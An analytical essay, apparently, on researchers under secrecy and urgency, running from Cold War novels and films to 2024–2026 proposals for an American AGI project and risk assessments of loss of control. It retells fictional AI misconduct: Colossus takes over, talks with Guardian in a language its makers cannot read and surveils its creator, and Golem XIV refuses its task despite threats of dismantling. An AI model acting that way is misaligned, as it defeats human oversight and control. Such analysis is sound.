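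The minister then sensibly sends for the two prisoners who know the machines. Pryanchikov laughs at the idea of two months and starts drawing on the minister's notepad. Bobynin sits down without permission and tells Abakumov, "you need me, but I don't need you." The state has taken his freedom and a bomb has killed his wife and child, so the minister has nothing left to threaten him with. When Abakumov asks how to speed things up, Bobynin says that he can't, but complains about things that slow the work down, including missing parts, poor food, the ban on Sunday walks, and a security officer who questioned everybody for two weeks over a damaged lathe that would have cost thirty roubles to mend. This goes against premise 7 of the urgency argument, that the state's demands make the programme faster. Abakumov learns the truth about the schedule only because Bobynin is no longer afraid of him.

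The schedule also makes the testing unreliable. Number Seven has no time for a proper test of how many words a listener can make out, and the results of such tests are discouraging. Instead, Yakonov listens while Mamurin reads from a newspaper over the circuit. He guesses the words he can't hear through the crackling and screeching, forgets that he guessed them, and concludes that the sound is better than it was before dinner. Almost everyone agrees, but Bobynin tells them that they need a method. The novel isn't evidence of how often this happens in real laboratories, but Solzhenitsyn knew the procedure well from working on such listening tests at Marfino.

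### Why Rubin helps

Lev Rubin, a linguist imprisoned since 1945, is still a convinced communist. Officers ask him to identify a caller by voice from a taped telephone call. In the lightened version, the caller, a diplomat named Innokenty Volodin, is trying to warn a professor of medicine not to give a new drug to French colleagues. The secret police mean to let the professor hand it over and then make a political case of it.

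Rubin thinks no one in his right mind could treat a medical discovery as a state secret. He can't help liking the caller, and the two officers in charge of the tape disgust him so much that he has to look away. For a moment he hopes the technician will press the wrong button and wipe the recording.

Then Rubin talks himself into helping. He reasons that the state considers it vital to claim that Russians made every scientific discovery, so a man who thinks otherwise is "objectively" standing in the way of progress, whatever he intended. He also thinks "drug" may have been a code word. He decides that he owes his loyalty to his country and its principles rather than to the thugs who happen to represent them, and agrees to try. As he walks down the stairs, he feels the thrill of a new problem, because nobody has yet made a science of "voice-printing" and he will have to invent one in days.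 Rotblat found that the same curiosity was the most common motive at Los Alamos.

Rubin goes wrong because he uses the word "objectively" to disregard all the evidence he has, not because he is stupid or cowardly or has much to gain by helping. He can judge for himself that the drug is harmless to the state, that the caller is decent and that the officers are not, but he acts instead on a claim he can't check, that history requires him to help the officers.

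The restored version makes Rubin's choice much easier to defend. Volodin telephones the American embassy to warn that a Soviet agent in New York is about to collect secret information about nuclear weapons. The call could wreck a real operation, so Rubin no longer has to persuade himself that the secret matters. But the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb four months before the novel begins, so one more delivery of information was worth less than it would have been in 1945.

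Rubin had thought that his science would find the guilty man, but the state uses it to narrow the list of suspects. When his analysis leaves two, Oskolupov wants both arrested, even though Rubin protests that one of them must be innocent.

### What refusal costs Nerzhin

Gleb Nerzhin is a mathematician and the author's alter ego. On the first evening, his former teacher Verenyov, who has come to Marfino to expand its work on codes, asks him to join. Verenyov could have refused the posting, but the state doubled his salary and he has four children. He tells Nerzhin that he will get a pardon and a flat in Moscow if the work goes well.

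Nerzhin knows he could lose the meat at dinner, butter at breakfast and clean sheet he has at Marfino, and that in the camps he would work until the skin came off his hands. But cryptography would take fourteen hours a day and leave no time for his own writing, a secret history of the Soviet Union after Lenin. He asks himself, "What was the point of living if comfort was all that mattered?" As for the pardon, he tells Verenyov that the state should first admit it is wrong to imprison people for their thoughts, and then the prisoners will see whether they can forgive it.

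Nerzhin does not object to codes or the telephone in themselves. He would rather stay in the acoustics laboratory, where he has been classifying voices. Rubin's method of tracing the caller, Volodin, depends on that kind of research. Nerzhin refuses to give the state his whole mind, but he has already done some of the work that helps it catch Volodin.

Yakonov writes "Transfer for Nerzhin" on his desk pad. Later that evening he adds the name of Khorobrov, an engineer who cited the constitution and went to bed after twelve hours of work. At the end of the novel, guards drive a group of prisoners towards the camps in a van with "Meat" painted on it in several languages. A French journalist sees the van and notes that Moscow has an excellent food supply.

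Another prisoner, the physicist Illarion Gerasimovich, could earn his release by designing hidden cameras for the police. His wife has begged him to invent something that will bring him home, but he refuses because he won't help put people in prison. He objects to how the work would be used, so he would refuse even if the state treated him well. Dmitri Sologdin bargains instead. *The ideal meeting* (Sarkar, 2015) reproduces a scene from the restored edition in which Sologdin visits Professor Chelnov, an older inmate who has been working on speech encryption. Sologdin solves the encoding problem, burns his drawing, and offers to reconstruct it on his own terms. The deadline that officials use to pressure the prisoners also gives Sologdin leverage, because Yakonov needs a success so badly that he has to listen.

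### The real Marfino and Kopelev's memoir

Marfino existed, and its engineers worked on secret telephony. Weerakoon (1972), in *Alexander Solzhenitsyn*, a short study by an admirer of Trotsky, outlines Solzhenitsyn's own imprisonment. The secret police arrested him in 1945 over letters to a friend that criticised Stalin, and he got eight years without a trial. He spent four of them in prison research, where, he later said, "the standard was so high that any scientist would have been proud to work". He spent the last three in a special camp in a mining region of Kazakhstan. Nerzhin's transfer therefore resembles Solzhenitsyn's own. The conversation with Verenyov is harder to verify, since Solzhenitsyn is the only witness to his own motives and had every opportunity to present them favourably.

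Solzhenitsyn based Rubin on Lev Kopelev, a fellow prisoner and scholar of German literature, who published his own account in *Ease My Sorrows*. According to Kopelev, the voice identification happened. The real caller had telephoned the American embassy about atomic espionage, as in the restored novel. Kopelev regarded the man as a traitor and investigated willingly. He recalled matching the voice to one of the suspects, and he hoped to found a new discipline, which he called phonoscopy.

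Kopelev's memoir suggests that he had less to overcome than Rubin does in the 1968 version of the novel. A believing communist who thought a man was betraying his country's atomic secrets didn't need a theory of progress to justify catching him. By changing the secret to please the censors, Solzhenitsyn also made the argument for secrecy look weaker than it had looked to Kopelev. The restored text is therefore the better one for understanding why decent people cooperate. Kopelev's account also has limits, because he wrote it about three decades later, after he had lost his faith in communism.

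Readers have disagreed about what the prisoners' choices mean. The Solzhenitsyn Center guide, which adapts essays by the scholar Edward Ericson, emphasises individual conscience. Nerzhin moves away from Marxism and learns to shape his own soul, while Rubin is a man of conscience despite his "blind fidelity" to Marxism. The Hungarian Marxist critic Georg Lukács admired the novel as a revival of socialist realism, but thought Solzhenitsyn judged Stalinism from the standpoint of ordinary people rather than a socialist one. On the guide's reading, Nerzhin's refusal is enough in itself. For a reader like Lukács, it leaves the institution intact, and the novel partly supports this view because Yakonov still has nearly three hundred other prisoners.

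### A result hidden from the Pentagon

Unlike Nerzhin, Peter Hogarth, the mathematician who narrates Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), joins a secret Pentagon project by choice and faces no threat of a labour camp. Lem modelled the project on the Manhattan Project and set it on a former nuclear test site in the Nevada desert. Its scientists study a repeating stream of neutrinos from space, which the government suspects is a message from another civilisation.

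In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), officials want scientists to decode a message from space under military supervision and to say nothing about it outside the project. They justify this by saying that the message might contain something useful in war and that the Soviet Union could be receiving it too. Most of the scientists accept these conditions so that they can work on what they see as the greatest discovery in history. Peter Hogarth, a mathematician on the project, writes an account of it to be published after his death.

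The scientists struggle to decode the signal, but they use a small part of it to make a strange substance, which one group names Frog Eggs and another Lord of the Flies. The physicist Donald Prothero then notices that the substance appears to shift the energy of a nuclear reaction to a different place. If the effect worked on a larger scale, a government could set off an atomic explosion anywhere on Earth at the speed of light, without a missile or warning. Prothero confides in Hogarth, and they call it the TX effect, for tele-explosion.

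Hogarth and Prothero decide to continue the experiments without telling anyone else. They reason that if the Pentagon heard of the effect, it would try to build the weapon, and the Soviet Union would have to find the same effect quickly or attack before the Americans were ready. Szilard had also wanted physicists to withhold results in 1939, but he wanted to keep them from Germany, whereas Hogarth and Prothero are hiding theirs from the government that employs them.

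They use the state's own methods to do so. Two men decide what everyone else needs to know, on evidence nobody else can check, because they think the danger is too great for open discussion. They have better motives than General Groves had for keeping the Manhattan Project from Congress, but the people whose lives are at stake have no more say. In their favour, they use the time to find out whether the danger is real.

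The danger turns out not to be real. The more energy Hogarth and Prothero try to send, and the further they try to send it, the less they can control where it arrives. This makes it useless as a weapon, because it might explode over its owner's capital. Hogarth is relieved, and comes to suspect that the senders protected their message against this sort of misuse, though he can't prove it.

Hogarth also learns that the government has a second team working on the same signal, in deeper secrecy than his own. This weakens his reasoning more than the failed experiment does. His silence could help only if premise 2 of the secrecy argument held, that nobody else would soon reach the result independently. With the second team at work, the silence he thought might protect the world could have done so for only a few months, or less. He could not have allowed for this because the state had compartmentalised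 him too, so he did not know about the other team.

Critics differ over how much of the novel is about the Cold War. Peter Swirski, in *Between Literature and Science* (2000), takes its picture of research seriously and looks at how military and social pressures affect what scientists do. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, in a 1991 essay, is more interested in the failure to understand the message, which he reads as a problem about the limits of human knowledge. The TX episode supports both readings. The Pentagon's purposes lead Prothero and Hogarth to see a possible bomb in a message from the stars, and they are wrong.

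Lem returned to military research in *Golem XIV*, a 1981 book that presents itself as the lectures of a superintelligent computer. In its foreword, dated 2027, the Pentagon has spent decades and $276 billion on a series of machines meant to plan strategy better than any general. Once the computers become intelligent enough, they lose interest in the task. One announces that questions about the nature of existence matter more than geopolitics, and recommends general disarmament. Golem XIV declines to care about American supremacy, even when officials threaten to dismantle it, and ends up lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lem is mocking premise 7, since more speed and money produce a better machine but no longer get the state what it was racing for. The book is very weak evidence about real AI systems, because Lem simply decides that great intelligence leads to philosophy.

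### A machine that leaves no time for doubt

Jones's *Colossus* (1966) is cruder as fiction than the other two novels, but it takes the case for speed further. Charles Forbin, a computer expert, has led the secret construction of a defence computer inside the Rocky Mountains for the United States of North America. It will collect intelligence, decide whether an attack has begun and fire the country's nuclear missiles without human approval. The builders have sealed it in to protect it from enemies, so Americans cannot switch it off.

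The president explains that people are too slow and too emotional for this job, while a machine feels no fear, hatred or anger. He argues that no enemy will attack if it knows the machine will answer at once. The president is glad to be rid of the burden. Forbin raises doubts, but he has given years to the project and goes ahead when the president does.

In most arguments from urgency, officials assert premise 8, that there is no time to check before acting, and other people can dispute it. Forbin's team makes the premise true by building Colossus to act before a human could, so nobody has time to check anything once it is running.

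The plan depends on the other side having nothing similar. Almost as soon as Colossus starts, it reports that the Soviet Union has its own defence computer, called Guardian. Both governments kept their projects so secret that each handed its missiles to a machine without knowing the other was about to do the same, and so neither considered what would happen when the two machines made contact. The machines ask for a link, exchange mathematics, and soon communicate in a language their makers can't follow. When the two leaders cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other country, and the leaders restore the link.

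Forbin then comes under a stricter form of the controls that governments place on secret researchers. Colossus has his Soviet counterpart killed to stop the two men from conspiring. It needs Forbin alive, so it sets his timetable and watches him day and night through cameras and microphones. In Joseph Sargent's film of the book, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), it also objects to the amount of vermouth in his martini. Forbin gains some privacy by persuading the machine that he needs time alone with a mistress. A colleague, Cleo Markham, plays the part and carries messages to people trying to disarm the missiles, but Colossus finds out and the attempt fails.

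The story reads most obviously as a warning against giving weapons to computers. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards treats the film as part of a wider American picture of the Cold War, in which the world had become a single enclosed battlefield and computers offered the prospect of total control over it. On his reading, the machine continues what its makers were already trying to do. The ending supports him, because Colossus points out that it has prevented war, as its makers wanted, and then promises to deal with famine and disease. Forbin swears that he will never come to love it, but he doesn't show that it has misunderstood its instructions.

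Jones makes Colossus reliable, but reliability was the doubtful part of the president's case. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training program on the live system. Officers compared the display with satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and stood down. Colossus was built to remove the kind of human delay that gave these officers a few minutes to check.

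### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) starts from the same argument. In a surprise test, 22 per cent of American missile officers fail to turn their keys when ordered to launch. An official concludes that the men are the weak point and has them replaced by a computer. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into the computer by accident and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The machine keeps playing after he hangs up, and tries to find the real launch codes.

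Stephen Falken, the programmer who wrote the machine's games, has left the project. He lost his wife and son, and he gave up because he could not teach the machine that some wars have no winner. He is officially dead because the government gave him a new name for security reasons. Secrecy has therefore put the one person who understands the machine's mistake out of reach, and a schoolboy has to find him.

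According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the weekend it opened. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, he put his notes aside and described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

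Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It set a national policy for the security of telecommunications and computer systems and gave the leading technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The directive covered sensitive unclassified information as well as classified information.

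Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question, but weaker evidence that there would have been no directive without it. Jimmy Carter had signed an order on protecting government communications in 1977, and specialists had warned about computer break-ins since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the screenwriters, so some of what alarmed Reagan had come from an expert. Vessey's answer came from an inquiry into real systems. Reagan also knew that he had been watching fiction, which is not always as clear to readers of a scenario that assigns dates to events, such as *AI 2027*.

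The directive dealt with intruders, one of the film's two subjects, but not with the other, the decision to take people out of the launch process. It also extended official control over knowledge. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under it that defined sensitive information very broadly, and government officials visited companies that sold access to databases to ask about foreign users. Researchers and librarians protested that the state was trying to restrict material that anyone could already read. The administration withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for the government's unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, instead of the NSA.

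## Proposals for an American superintelligence project, 2024–2026

Since 2024, several Americans have proposed or predicted a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Every version depends on a small number of specialists agreeing to work under new conditions, but some proposals barely mention these specialists.

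### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. According to Fortune (2025), he meant it to alert leaders about AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had about the Soviet threat in 1946. He has since started a hedge fund, which gives him a financial as well as a reputational stake in rapid progress.

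In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading laboratories to merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He doubts that the researchers will become military employees. The arrangement could resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the companies would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

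Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring. They would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling the most sensitive secrets, and have "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't explain whether he means leaving the site, the job or the country, which would be very different demands.

He justifies the restrictions mainly by the danger of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the weights its top priority, he argues, a private company probably couldn't stop it without help from the American intelligence agencies. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than the one for keeping general ideas secret, because a rival that fails to steal the weights must pay for its own training run. It supports guarding the weights and the people who can reach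 them, but doesn't by itself show that researchers without such access should give up the freedom to leave.

Aschenbrenner also argues from urgency. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war and that the government must be ready to make hard decisions while the facts change every week. He argues that governments act too late, citing the early history of the atomic bomb, when a sluggish committee gave Fermi only $6,000 after months of waiting. Rotblat's experience in 1944 suggests a second danger, that a project may continue after its original reason has gone.

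Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", a prediction of what will happen whether anyone likes it or not, but at the end of the chapter he tells his fellow researchers that "it will be our duty to serve the free world". Even if the state does ask for their help, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to give it. Whether the prediction comes true also depends partly on them, because the project needs researchers, and those who believe it is inevitable have less reason to think that refusing would matter.

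### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. Congress created the commission to advise it on the security effects of trade with China.

Under the recommendation, Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for military orders. The commission made no demands of individual researchers.

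The programme might still have placed demands on them. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it would need contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project had, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The University of California ran Los Alamos under such a contract, but the scientists there still had their mail censored and were followed by security agents. We can therefore infer very little about what employees will face from the fact that their employer is under contract.

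The commission's evidence was thin as well. The newsletter Hyperdimensional said the recommendation read like an insertion and reported finding the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the 800-page report. Kuiken argued for urgency on the grounds that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected.

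This may be reasonable advice for planning a reserve, since intelligence does miss things, but it is a seriously flawed argument for a race because no finding about China could count against it. Evidence that China is close supports racing, and a lack of evidence is taken to mean only that the surprise is still to come. American planners reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles before 1961.

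### Gladstone AI's interviews

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the fullest account of what such a project would demand of its staff. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence officers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They quote most of these specialists anonymously and black out parts of the text.

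They start from the premise that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at these laboratories were born abroad and that a fairly large share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials said that Beijing pressures people, including American citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives in China. They said the pressure begins with a parent's medical care or a brother's career and, in some cases, ends with imprisonment.

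Harris and Harris conclude that a project would need to ask employees detailed questions about where their relatives live and where they have travelled, and to check the answers. It would also need to monitor staff and their communications continuously, which could include making them hand over personal phones and laptops. They themselves call some of these measures "privacy-violating". They also want new laboratories built far from cities, because spies can eavesdrop more easily in a crowded district. Finally, they want an executive order that would let companies dismiss people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

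They would still admit some foreigners, because many of the best researchers come from abroad, and they propose expanding the scheme that lets US national laboratories give foreign staff limited access to secrets. They think the ordinary clearance process is too slow and misses too much. Because China puts pressure on families, suspicion would still fall mainly on Chinese and Chinese-American researchers, even those who had done nothing wrong. Rotblat could refute his dossier because it contained dates and places, but a researcher whom the project turned away because of an aunt in Shanghai would have no specific allegation to refute.

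The interviews support some claims better than others. People inside the laboratories are well placed to describe sloppy security, and several independently did. A former OpenAI researcher, for example, described two flaws that together could have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, and said that managers left them open for months. The claim that China has penetrated every laboratory is harder to assess. It rests on the judgement of former counterintelligence officials, and readers can't see how the authors chose these officials or what the officials based their judgement on.

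The report also contains evidence against relying on secrecy. Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have, so restrictions could protect only later discoveries. Researchers told them that one such discovery might make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A state might therefore want to watch its researchers constantly, but such a secret could easily escape anyway.

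Security would also slow the work down, as the authors accept. They write that falling behind China because of excessive security would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft. The arguments for secrecy and urgency therefore conflict within the same project, and somebody has to decide how much speed to give up for a given restriction.

Two of the paper's other findings concern researchers' consciences. The specialists interviewed for it insisted that defence alone could not protect a project, so the project would have to include, from the first day, operations to disrupt Chinese AI work. Anyone who joined to do research would also be joining a project that carried out those operations. The paper also predicts that many of the best researchers will accept remote sites and surveillance because they see their work as a calling. That is probably true of some of them, but their willingness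 to accept these conditions isn't evidence that the conditions are needed.

### What the law would allow

The commission's DX rating comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to accept national defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the president can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. By taking up most of the available computing power, a government might make large training runs impossible outside its own project without formally nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

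The Act gives the government much less power over individuals than over companies. Its power to give government orders priority applies only to contracts "other than contracts of employment". The government could order a company to deliver a model, as it threatened to do with Anthropic in 2026, but it could not use that power to order an engineer to stay and build one. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans involuntary servitude, is also an obstacle to forced civilian work, although the Supreme Court has allowed military conscription. A company under orders could still make relocation or a security clearance a condition of the job.

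The courts have also limited what a president can do to companies in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them without Congress's approval.

Controls on information could restrict researchers more directly. The "born secret" doctrine in atomic energy law would cover a bomb design produced by an AI model, but not a new way of training the model. Congress would have to create a similar category for AI. It is also uncertain whether the doctrine would survive a full legal challenge. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September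 after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

A third law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. The patent office can show patent applications to defence agencies, and if one of them thinks that publication might harm national security, the office issues an order. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor may appeal and claim compensation, but anyone who knowingly discloses the invention risks two years in prison.

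The Act applies even to research the government did not fund. But it takes effect only when someone applies for a patent, which is a major weakness for AI because a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead.

### George Davida's cipher device

In October 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. The following April he received a secrecy order that forbade him to publish the principles of the invention or discuss them with anyone who did not already know them. Violating the order could bring a $10,000 fine and prison.

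Davida had no clearance and had never agreed to keep anything secret. His university's job was to publish research, and its chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly that the order threatened academic freedom and that the government had given Davida no fair process. Officials withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, later called it a bureaucratic mistake.

At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received an order covering a voice scrambler they had designed for radios and telephones. They also went to the press, but they had no chancellor to speak for them, and their order lasted six months, until October, compared with two months for Davida's. The inventions themselves may partly explain the difference, but Davida's case suggests that an institution willing to protest helps protect a researcher.

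Until the 1970s, governments had done most of the serious work on codes. When university researchers began publishing powerful methods, the NSA understandably worried that foreign governments would adopt them and that it might lose the ability to read their messages. But the researchers worked in several countries and built on published results, so silencing one of them could only delay the spread of an idea until someone else had it.

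Inman began seeking an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with Davida as a member. The next year the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors and journals would remain free to publish.

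Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would damage the field and that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography to protect their data. The scheme went ahead, but the NSA objected to few of the papers it received, and the practice gradually faded.

This was close to what Szilard had proposed in 1939, except that a state agency, the NSA, took the place of cooperating physicists. The agency's role made its requests harder to refuse, because authors knew it could also ask for secrecy orders. The requests were also harder to judge, since the NSA could not explain which foreign codes a paper endangered without revealing what it could read. But the scheme dealt with particular papers for particular reasons and left the final decision to the author. The proposals for an AGI project would put whole teams under permanent restrictions because some of their future results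 might be dangerous.

### Alternatives to a takeover

Some who expect more state control of AI think it is unlikely to come through a single project. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would more likely increase its control in steps, choosing from many kinds of oversight and control while the companies remained privately owned. Officials could begin with reporting rules and security standards, then add background checks or control over releases. Each step would need less money and political agreement than a takeover.

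A drawback of gradual control is that researchers may never face an obvious moment of choice. Feynman had one afternoon to decide whether to work on the bomb, and he knew he was deciding. For an engineer whose employer adds a background check one year and a government review the next, each new demand looks small beside the ones already in force.

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", a model less like the Manhattan Project. Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies, which would also have stronger rules for their own management. Bostrom hopes that foreign countries with a stake in the results would have less reason to race or attack. Researchers would remain company employees, subject to whatever security rules the host government set.

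The main weakness of Bostrom's model is that foreign shareholders must trust the host government. Washington could cut them out or seize the companies once the technology became valuable enough, so Beijing might not regard shares as much protection. Wealthier investors would also own more. A supporter of a national project could reply that distributing shares does nothing to prevent theft of the AI itself. Bostrom presents the model as one that could work quickly through existing law, which is an advantage over designs that need new international bodies.

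Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central project less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. She bases her answers on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her main concern is that technical staff will be the first to see a dangerous capability, possibly before training has finished, and that their leaders may hear about it too late.

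Her first remedy is for teams to report on a fixed schedule, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for stopping the project. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

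She also proposes a dissent channel that would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. A surrogate could present a complaint to keep the person who raised it anonymous. Whistleblower law would protect people who used the channel. Current US law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger", and she suggests covering anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Technical staff, as well as leaders, could trigger an emergency pause. A board of experts with legal powers from Congress would have to approve major steps such as training a new model.

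These rights would have helped Rotblat, whom security officers forbade to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, but would not by themselves have helped Oppenheimer, because the government punished his advice by taking away his clearance. A surrogate offers limited anonymity when only three people on a team could know the fact in question. A pause triggered by staff would conflict with the urgency argument, and a leader who believes China is weeks behind will want to overrule it. The board's legal power therefore matters more than the staff's right to object.

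Harris and Harris agree with part of this, although they want a project and she is neutral. They call for whistleblower protection, a duty to report problems, and direct contact between government overseers and researchers because, they say, some companies already filter what officials hear. One former researcher said laboratories try to crack down on staff they suspect of talking to the government. In that case, secrecy protects the employer from the state, and a government project might make it easier for a worried researcher to be heard.

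### Does the race defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct attack on the case for racing. For the sake of argument, it accepts the two assumptions behind that case, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. It then argues that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

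If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to stop an American project before it finished, by sabotage or even by attacking data centres. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. China might not understand what was at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might hide the project, though this is probably impossible for a project of this size. China might also think that it could win, which means that the race is close and the United States might lose.

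If the United States built superintelligence first, only an extremely fast jump in capability would give it a decisive advantage, since a slow one would let others catch up. A fast jump is also when developers are most likely to lose control of the system. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overwhelm the democracy that the project was meant to defend. Working fast and in secret would make this worse by shutting the public out.

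Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and each races only because it expects the other to. Suppose a state scores 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back scores 1 + 3*p* on average and racing scores 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections could raise *p*, which is why Katzke and Futerman hope for an agreement that each side can verify.

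This result depends on scoring mutual restraint at 4 and winning alone at 3. If a state prefers winning alone, the scores are reversed and racing is always the better choice. Kuiken seems to hold this view. When Axios asked him about losing control of AGI, he answered that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That is a good reason to prefer an American winner if someone must win, but it doesn't address whether the winner would be able to control the AGI.

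Harris and Harris have a better reply. They agree that the project would use too much energy to conceal, and that China would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American effort. But they think private companies are already provoking China by saying they intend to build superintelligence, and that these companies have worse security than a government project would. If so, cancelling the project would not remove the danger of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports both sides' concern about war, since it finds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

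The two sides disagree much more about cooperation. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they interviewed took seriously the idea of working with China or Russia on superintelligence. They cite Russia's violation of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up, and say that the tamper-proof chips needed to check an agreement are years away. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, as the activities covered by successful arms treaties have been. Their expectation seems doubtful while companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres that serve paying customers. However, the case against cooperation depends on there being no way to verify an agreement now, and Harris and Harris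 themselves want the government to develop one.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare a national project with other paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. One is "light touch", in which private companies continue with little regulation. Another is "threat of sabotage", in which countries hold one another back by threatening to interfere. Barnett and Scher favour building an "off switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, followed by an international halt. They rate each path for four dangers, including a lasting bad order such as a worldwide dictatorship.

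| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate a national project better than light touch on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but worse on war and dictatorship. They rate it no better on loss of control, which they expect by default from any superintelligence built soon. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the rating for the off switch assumes that countries agree to it. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control could accept most of their reasoning and still choose the project.

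Aschenbrenner thinks a national project would help with control. A government with a clear lead could use some of it to work on safety, while competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down. His argument depends on the lead being long, visible and safe from theft. If China were only weeks behind, the project would be under the same pressure as the companies, and he admits he isn't confident the government would handle it well.

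### The nuclear analogy

Most of these proposals rest on the belief that advanced AI resembles the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds the analogy useful in showing how a dangerous amount of responsibility can fall on one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make a release decision that may eventually affect millions.

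The harm comes about differently, however, because a president who orders a launch knows the targets, whereas a company releases a model to huge numbers of people, some of whom may later use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Aschenbrenner uses the same comparison to argue for a government takeover, saying that no chief executive should have a nuclear button. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to combine with a plan to build it as fast as possible.

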